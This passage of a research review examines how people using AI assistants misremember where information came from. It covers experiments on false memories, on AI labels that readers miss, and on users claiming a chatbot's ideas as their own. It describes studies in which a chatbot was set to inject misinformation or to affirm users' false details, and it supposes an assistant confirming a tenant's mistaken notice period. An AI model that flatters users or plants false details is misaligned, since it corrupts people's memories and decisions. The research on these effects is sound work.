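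One hypothesis is that owners catch more errors because they know what the documents contain. They may recognise a flatmate's name or remember that the lease changed last year. They may also notice that something is missing, which a stranger cannot do from the quoted passage alone. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessed a system that answers questions about scientific papers. One concern was that users would not notice an omission unless they had read the paper closely. An expert's concern about unfamiliar readers does not show that familiar readers notice omissions.

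The opposing hypothesis is that owners accept more errors because the file feels familiar. A tenant who once signed the old lease may recognise the page and the figure of 30 days, and take that recognition as confirmation. Participants in the eyewitness experiments made a similar mistake when they accepted that a picture had contained objects they had only read about. Owners might also skip the check because they think they remember the answer. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers to political questions slightly more, perhaps because they had asked questions that fitted their existing views, but the researchers did not measure those views.

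Both hypotheses could be right, but for different errors. Owning the documents should help users most when the assistant cites someone else's document, as with the flatmate's 90 days. It could hurt them most when the assistant cites an outdated document they once relied on.

Researchers could test this by pairing people and having each person check answers about their own archive and their partner's, with the same kinds of planted errors in each. They would need to count rejected correct answers as well as caught errors, because an owner who was suspicious of every answer would also catch many errors.

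## Experiments on how well users remember where information came from

A tenant can check a citation while the answer is on the screen, but weeks later may have only a memory of "60 days" and of where it came from. Researchers have recently begun to test this kind of memory in people who use AI, after delays of a few minutes to a week. They used articles, health advice, trivia, writing tasks and a crime video instead of people's own files, so the results are better evidence of which mistakes people make than of how often they would make them with their own documents.

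A user can make three different mistakes about an assistant's answer:

- The user takes the assistant's words for the document's. For example, the tenant remembers reading in the renewal that notice must go by registered post, but only the assistant mentioned the post.
- The user takes the assistant's words for their own thoughts. The tenant remembers working out that leaving in June avoids paying rent twice, but the assistant worked it out.
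- The user recalls the wrong document. The tenant remembers "60 days" from the landlord's email, but the assistant quoted it from the renewal.

Researchers have directly tested whether people confuse an AI's words with those of an article or other material, and whether they claim a chatbot's ideas as their own. The closest evidence on whether people confuse one document with another comes from experiments using trivia on websites.

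### The assistant's words remembered as the document's

*When Hallucinations Travel* (2026) reports the two experiments that most closely resemble the use of a document assistant. Both are about choosing a medication. Participants first reviewed standard information and then received an AI reply whose false claims varied in severity.

In the first experiment, with 295 people, more severe falsehoods caused more confusion about sources. The effect was strongest when the falsehood was a made-up account of how one thing causes another. The falsehoods also changed how people understood a risk and how they weighed how quickly a drug works against how long it lasts.

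The second experiment analysed what 242 participants said aloud. Those who had received more severe falsehoods used more of the AI's material when they talked through their decision. They were less critical of it and relied less on the original information. When they later recalled the interaction, they also reasoned less about where claims had come from. The falsehoods had less effect on what people passed on to others and on how they reflected afterwards.

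A causal explanation may be especially easy to misattribute because people making decisions need reasons, and an explanation that connects the facts soon becomes part of their own account. A tenant might hear from an assistant that notice is 60 days "because the fixed term has ended" and later believe that the lease gives this reason. The experiments show that worse falsehoods cause more confusion, but they don't show how often ordinary answers cause confusion, because the researchers planted the falsehoods.

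*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared a misleading conversation about an article with a misleading summary of it. Hedrih (2026) describes the procedure in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. Each of 180 people read one article, on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK, and then did a short unrelated task. They were then split into five groups of 36. One group did nothing more with the article. Another read an accurate AI-written summary, and a third read a misleading one. The last two groups discussed the article with GPT-4o, which stuck to the facts with one group and mixed false points with true ones in the other.

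Everyone then judged whether each of 15 points had appeared in the article. Ten had appeared and five were false. The people who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points, recognised the fewest true ones, and were the least confident in their memories.

The evidence about summaries is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues state in their abstract that the misleading summary also increased false memories, while Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Both can be accurate if the average was higher but the groups were too small to confirm it. This matters for document assistants because many users ask for a summary and never discuss it.

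Participants took the test immediately and had to say only whether a point had been in the article. They could have answered "yes" because the point felt familiar, or because they trusted the chatbot's account of an article they only half remembered. In Lindsay and Johnson's eyewitness experiment, people made this kind of error on a yes-or-no test but avoided it when they had to name the source. Repeating the chatbot experiment with the options "article", "chatbot", "both" and "neither" would show how many of the errors were real confusion about the source.

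### The earlier experiment on witness interviews

In an earlier study, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera recording of a robbery. A control group went straight to the memory test. The other participants first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One of these asked about a security camera outside the shop where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

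Some participants answered these questions in a written survey. Others answered a scripted chatbot that asked one question after another. A third group answered a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each reply, and the researchers had instructed it to agree with the participant. When someone accepted the false detail about the car, this chatbot told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the car, and praised their attention.

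The table gives the average share of the five false details that people reported as true.

| Group | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed with the participant | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is the share of the five details that the average person in that group accepted (1.82 of five), although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of users.

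The scripted chatbot did not produce reliably more false memories than the survey, so the chat format was probably not the main cause. The more harmful chatbot also agreed with its users. They were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. Chan and colleagues emphasise that these users had just as many false memories a week later. But the control group's errors nearly doubled over that week, so the gap between the groups shrank from 26 percentage points to 16.

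An assistant that answers from documents could reinforce a user's mistake even though it isn't instructed to. For example, a tenant might ask "Which clause sets my 30 days' notice?" when the lease doesn't say 30 days, and the assistant might accept the number. The tenant would then remember both the number and the assistant's confirmation.

### Labels that readers miss

A label that identifies AI-written text might prevent people from crediting it to another source, but only if they notice and remember the label. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults a short text about nutrition that ChatGPT had written. For 383 of them, a sentence directly below the text identified ChatGPT as the writer. Participants rated the text, drafted a WhatsApp message to a friend about its contents, and then answered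 a question about whether the text had mentioned who wrote it.

Of the 383 people whose text had the label, 159 (41.5%) said that the text had named its author, and 135 (35%) correctly named ChatGPT or an AI. The paper's abstract gives 41.5% as the share who noticed the source, although some of them could not name it. Among people without a label, 6.9% wrongly thought that the text had named its author. The experiment cannot distinguish people who never saw the label from people who saw it and forgot it within minutes. Participants with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to name the AI.

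Only 17 of the 569 people who wrote a message mentioned AI. König and colleagues at one point describe this 3% as a share of the people who had noticed the label, but the 569 also include people whose text had no label. If all 17 had seen a label, the rate among people whose text had one would be about 6%, so most of them still left out the source when they first passed the information on.

This creates a particular problem for personal archives because the message becomes part of the archive. If the tenant copies an assistant's explanation into an email to the flatmate without mentioning the assistant, an assistant may later find the email and cite it as something the tenant wrote. The tenant, who has forgotten where the explanation came from, has little reason to question the citation.

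### The chatbot's ideas remembered as one's own

The most detailed study of AI users' source memory, *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people remember which ideas and sentences in their own work came from a chatbot. The 184 participants were adults in the UK and the US, and three-quarters of them used AI tools at least several times a week.

In the first session, each person worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and entered five ideas of one to three keywords for each. They thought of the ideas themselves for half of the problems. For the other half, they had to paste ideas from a chatbot running GPT-4.1-mini and could edit the pasted text only by deleting parts of it. They then produced one sentence about each of the 40 ideas, using the chatbot for half of them. An idea and its sentence could therefore come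 from the same source or from different ones.

About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had never seen. The original keywords did not appear. For each sentence, participants said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they reported whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, then answered the same question about the sentence itself. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the session would test their memory of their earlier work.

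| Idea from | Sentence by | Remembered working on it | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source | Confidence about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 98% | 92% | 92% | 85 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 88% | 79% | 89% | 79 |
| Person | Chatbot | 95% | 64% | 80% | 80 |
| Chatbot | Person | 97% | 38% | 79% | 80 |

The percentages are a statistical model's predictions for a typical participant and are somewhat higher than the raw averages. In the raw data, participants recognised 86.9% of the items they had worked on. They named the right source for 65.8% of the ideas and 72.8% of the sentences.

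When participants had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, they usually remembered the idea as their own. Their 38% accuracy was well below the 50% expected from guessing, so forgetting the source does not explain the result by itself.

Participants seem to have judged whose idea it was partly by who wrote the sentence. When they had written the sentence themselves, they claimed as their own 92% of their ideas and 62% of the chatbot's. When the chatbot had written it, they claimed 64% of their ideas and 21% of the chatbot's. Who wrote the sentence changed their answers about the idea by 28 to 42 percentage points, almost as much as the idea's true source, which changed them by 30 to 43 points. The idea's source changed their answers about who wrote the sentence by only 9 to 13 points.

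Zindulka and colleagues conclude that mixed work is harder to remember than work done entirely alone or entirely with AI, and they recommend keeping the AI's role consistent. But their results could also occur if people remembered both kinds of work equally well. Someone who remembered only who wrote a sentence, and assumed the idea came from the same source, would score well when the two sources matched and badly when they didn't. The test made this strategy attractive because it showed the sentence but not the idea. If people did this, advice to use AI for everything or nothing would improve their scores without improving their memory.

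Participants could also have recognised a chatbot's sentence by its style, and 58% reported using cues such as tone, length or American spelling. Zindulka and colleagues reply that style cannot explain rates of 80% to 90%, because people who try to spot AI-written text are usually right only 50% to 55% of the time. Style probably helped more than that comparison suggests, because those people were judging strangers' writing, while the participants knew their own.

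### Remembering and guessing

Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a multinomial processing tree, a model that separates memory from guessing. They estimated that people recognised 86% of the items they had worked on. For recognised items, people remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time, and otherwise guessed.

When people did not remember where an idea came from, they guessed that it was their own 57% of the time. But when they did not remember who wrote a sentence, they guessed the chatbot 60% of the time. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that ideas feel like one's own because they resemble thoughts, whereas fluent sentences resemble chatbot output.

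The tree model confirms that people remembered the sources of sentences better than those of ideas. Although the paper also presents it as support for the finding that using AI harmed source memory, the model does not confirm this, because it gave each person a single source-memory value for all ideas and so could not detect a difference between their own ideas and the chatbot's. The evidence for harm comes from the accuracy figures in the table. The model also failed one check of how well it fitted the data, probably because the sources of some sentences were easier to identify than those of others.

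### Why developing an idea makes it feel like one's own

Psychologists had found a similar effect before chatbots existed. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012), students in groups of four took turns suggesting unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Immediately afterwards, they imagined some of the group's ideas and wrote down three improvements to others. A week later, each student tried to list only the ideas they had originally suggested.

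In the first of two experiments, 27 students wrongly listed as their own an average of about 1.4 ideas that they had improved but other students had come up with. For other students' ideas that they had neither imagined nor improved, the average was 0.3. More than a third of the improved ideas that students listed as their own had come from someone else. In the second experiment, researchers asked 29 students for ways to improve their university and city, and the corresponding averages were 1.6 and 0.6.

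Imagining an idea did not have this effect, even though it helped students remember their own ideas just as much. In an earlier study, imagining an idea that another person had already improved did not have this effect either, so extra detail is not enough to cause the error. Personal relevance also does not seem to be the cause, because the students claimed as many ideas after improving them for someone over 65 as after improving them for themselves.

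Perfect and Stark explain the effect with source-monitoring theory. Improving an idea takes the same kind of mental effort as thinking of one, and people later remember improving an idea as having thought of it. The participants who wrote a sentence about the chatbot's keywords did similar work, which may be why they claimed so many of its ideas as their own.

By this account, people who use an assistant with their own files are most at risk of misattributing its answers when they build on them. A tenant who turns the assistant's argument about notice into a letter to the landlord, rather than just reading the answer "60 days", does the kind of work that makes an argument feel like one's own. If the argument is wrong, the tenant may look for the error in the lease or in their own reasoning and never suspect the assistant.

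### Confidence in mistaken memories

Participants in the chatbot study were nearly as confident about their worst answers as about their best. They rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 for the chatbot's ideas that they had developed themselves, where they were right 38% of the time, and at 85 for work they had done entirely alone, where they were right 92% of the time. The scale ran from "very unsure" to "very sure", so a rating of 80 does not mean they expected to be right 80% of the time. The small difference between the ratings still shows that participants did not sense how much less accurate they were on the chatbot's ideas.

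Confidence is informative if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. People's confidence about the source of the idea was 10.6 points higher when they were right than when they were wrong for work done entirely alone, and 5.0 points higher for work done entirely with the chatbot. For the mixed items, the differences were 1.7 and 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Confidence about the source of the sentence was more informative, with differences of 5.5 to 11.0 points across all four cases.

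At the end, participants estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. On average, their estimates were 12% higher than their actual scores for ideas and 6% higher for sentences. For example, a person who got 50 out of 100 ideas right would have claimed 56. The scores also counted unseen sentences that participants correctly rejected, which they may not have considered when estimating. Participants' estimates for ideas had almost no relation to their actual scores (a correlation of 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

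In the misleading-chatbot experiment, by contrast, the people with the most false memories were the least confident. The two results are compatible. Those participants had just read an article and then heard a contradictory account of it, so they had a reason for doubt. People doing the writing task met nothing that conflicted with their belief that an idea was their own. Most errors about a personal archive would probably resemble those in the writing task, since a user who misremembers a source rarely sees anything that contradicts the memory.

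### Recalling the wrong document

In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers remember which website a fact came from and whether an AI or a person had written the site. They told 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. Participants read short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content, such as ChatGPT, and three with human-written content, such as Wikipedia. They then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. After an unrelated task, they took a surprise test on those statements and 42 new ones. For each, they chose one of the six sites or "new".

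The method, called "Who Said What?", comes from social psychology, where researchers use it to find out whether people notice a speaker's gender or age without being asked to. It relies on the pattern of people's mistakes. Suppose the statement that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts appeared on ChatGPT. A reader who has forgotten the site but remembers that an AI wrote the statement will choose among the AI sites, so any mistake will be another AI site, such as Gemini. A reader who remembers neither will spread the mistakes over all five wrong sites. Two of those are AI sites, so about 40% of the mistakes should fall within the right category by chance. A higher share suggests that people remember the category.

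To correct for guessing, Metzger and colleagues used a processing tree with an extra step, in which a person who has forgotten the site may still remember its category. The model gave these probabilities:

| What people remembered | AI-written sites | Human-written sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they had seen the statement | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Which site it came from, if they recognised the statement | 0.01 | 0.05 |
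| Which category of site, if they had forgotten the site | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Participants remembered the statements well but barely remembered which site each came from. The estimates imply that when participants said they had seen a statement before, they chose the right site about 18% of the time for statements from AI sites and about 22% of the time for statements from human-written sites. Choosing among the six sites at random would give 17%.

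The estimate for the AI category is zero, but its margin of error extends to about 0.12, the estimate for the human category. The experiment is good evidence that people remembered little about either category, but weak evidence that they remembered AI sources worse than human ones.

Metzger and colleagues point out that participants may have ignored the sources altogether. Nobody had told them to pay attention to the sites, and their near-zero memory for particular sites fits this explanation. If they did ignore the sources, they never took in any information about AI that they could later forget. The researchers had also assigned statements to sites at random, so a fact about volleyball gave no hint of where it had appeared. In a personal archive, a fact usually does hint at its source. A person who remembers a notice period can infer that it came from a lease and not from a bank statement.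 This inference fails when several documents cover the same subject, as all four in the lease folder do.

The experiment comes closest to testing whether users recall the wrong document, but no participant asked an assistant a question or read an answer with citations. Zindulka and colleagues expect sources to be harder to remember when people search through an assistant. People who search themselves open pages and move between them, which gives each source memorable details. An assistant extracts the relevant text and presents it all in one chat window. They did not test this prediction, but it agrees with the general finding that people confuse sources more when the sources look alike.

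Their experiment did find that a familiar topic encourages false recognition. Participants claimed to remember working on 39% of the unseen sentences about problems they had tackled, compared with 18% of those about new problems. The unseen sentences about familiar problems contained invented product names, which should have made them easy to reject. People know most of the topics in their own archives well, so a tenant could easily mistake a clause from the flatmate's lease for one they had read in their own.

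### Whether thinking about sources helps

A source question prevented errors in the eyewitness experiments, but the experiments on AI users are less encouraging. Zindulka and colleagues and Metzger and colleagues asked every participant a source question about each item they recognised, and participants still made many errors, so asking is not enough to prevent them. Neither study had a comparison group that was not asked, so these studies cannot show whether the question helped.

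Studies in which participants improved ideas found similar results. According to Perfect and Stark, people continued to claim other people's ideas as their own even when researchers paid them to avoid it or asked them for the source of each idea. This is probably because examining a memory more carefully does not help if it resembles the memory of an idea the person produced. It also cannot recover a source that the person never noticed.

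Warnings have worked better, at least in research on misleading information from people. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* reviews studies in which people rejected more false details after learning that a report might contain errors, that its source was incompetent or untrustworthy, or what the experiment's real purpose was. In the paper's own experiment, participants who had already received false information were warned that other people's reports could be inconsistent with the event and told to rely on their own memory. They then accepted fewer false details in a recognition test.

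That result is relevant to archives because users often learn of an assistant's mistake only after reading its answer, so a warning that still works then is more useful than one that must come before the answer. The participants also had to remember one occasion from a series of similar ones, much as a tenant has to remember one lease among several. But advice to trust one's own memory suits a witness, who has nothing else to consult, whereas a tenant can open the lease, and the usefulness of a warning to do so would not depend on how well the tenant remembers it.

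Zindulka and colleagues suggest that assistants could use distinct colours or animations while the AI is producing text, so that people have more to remember it by. Assistants could also keep a history of prompts and revisions that shows who contributed what. The study did not test either proposal, and participants had no access to their chat logs. A history would probably help most with ideas, where memory was worst, provided that it recorded the ideas as well as the wording. The history would also have to stay with the text when someone copies the text into an email or a letter.

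A prompt might work better while people are reading than when they later try to remember. Metzger and colleagues plan a follow-up with American participants that makes the sources more prominent, to see whether people then remember which statements came from an AI.
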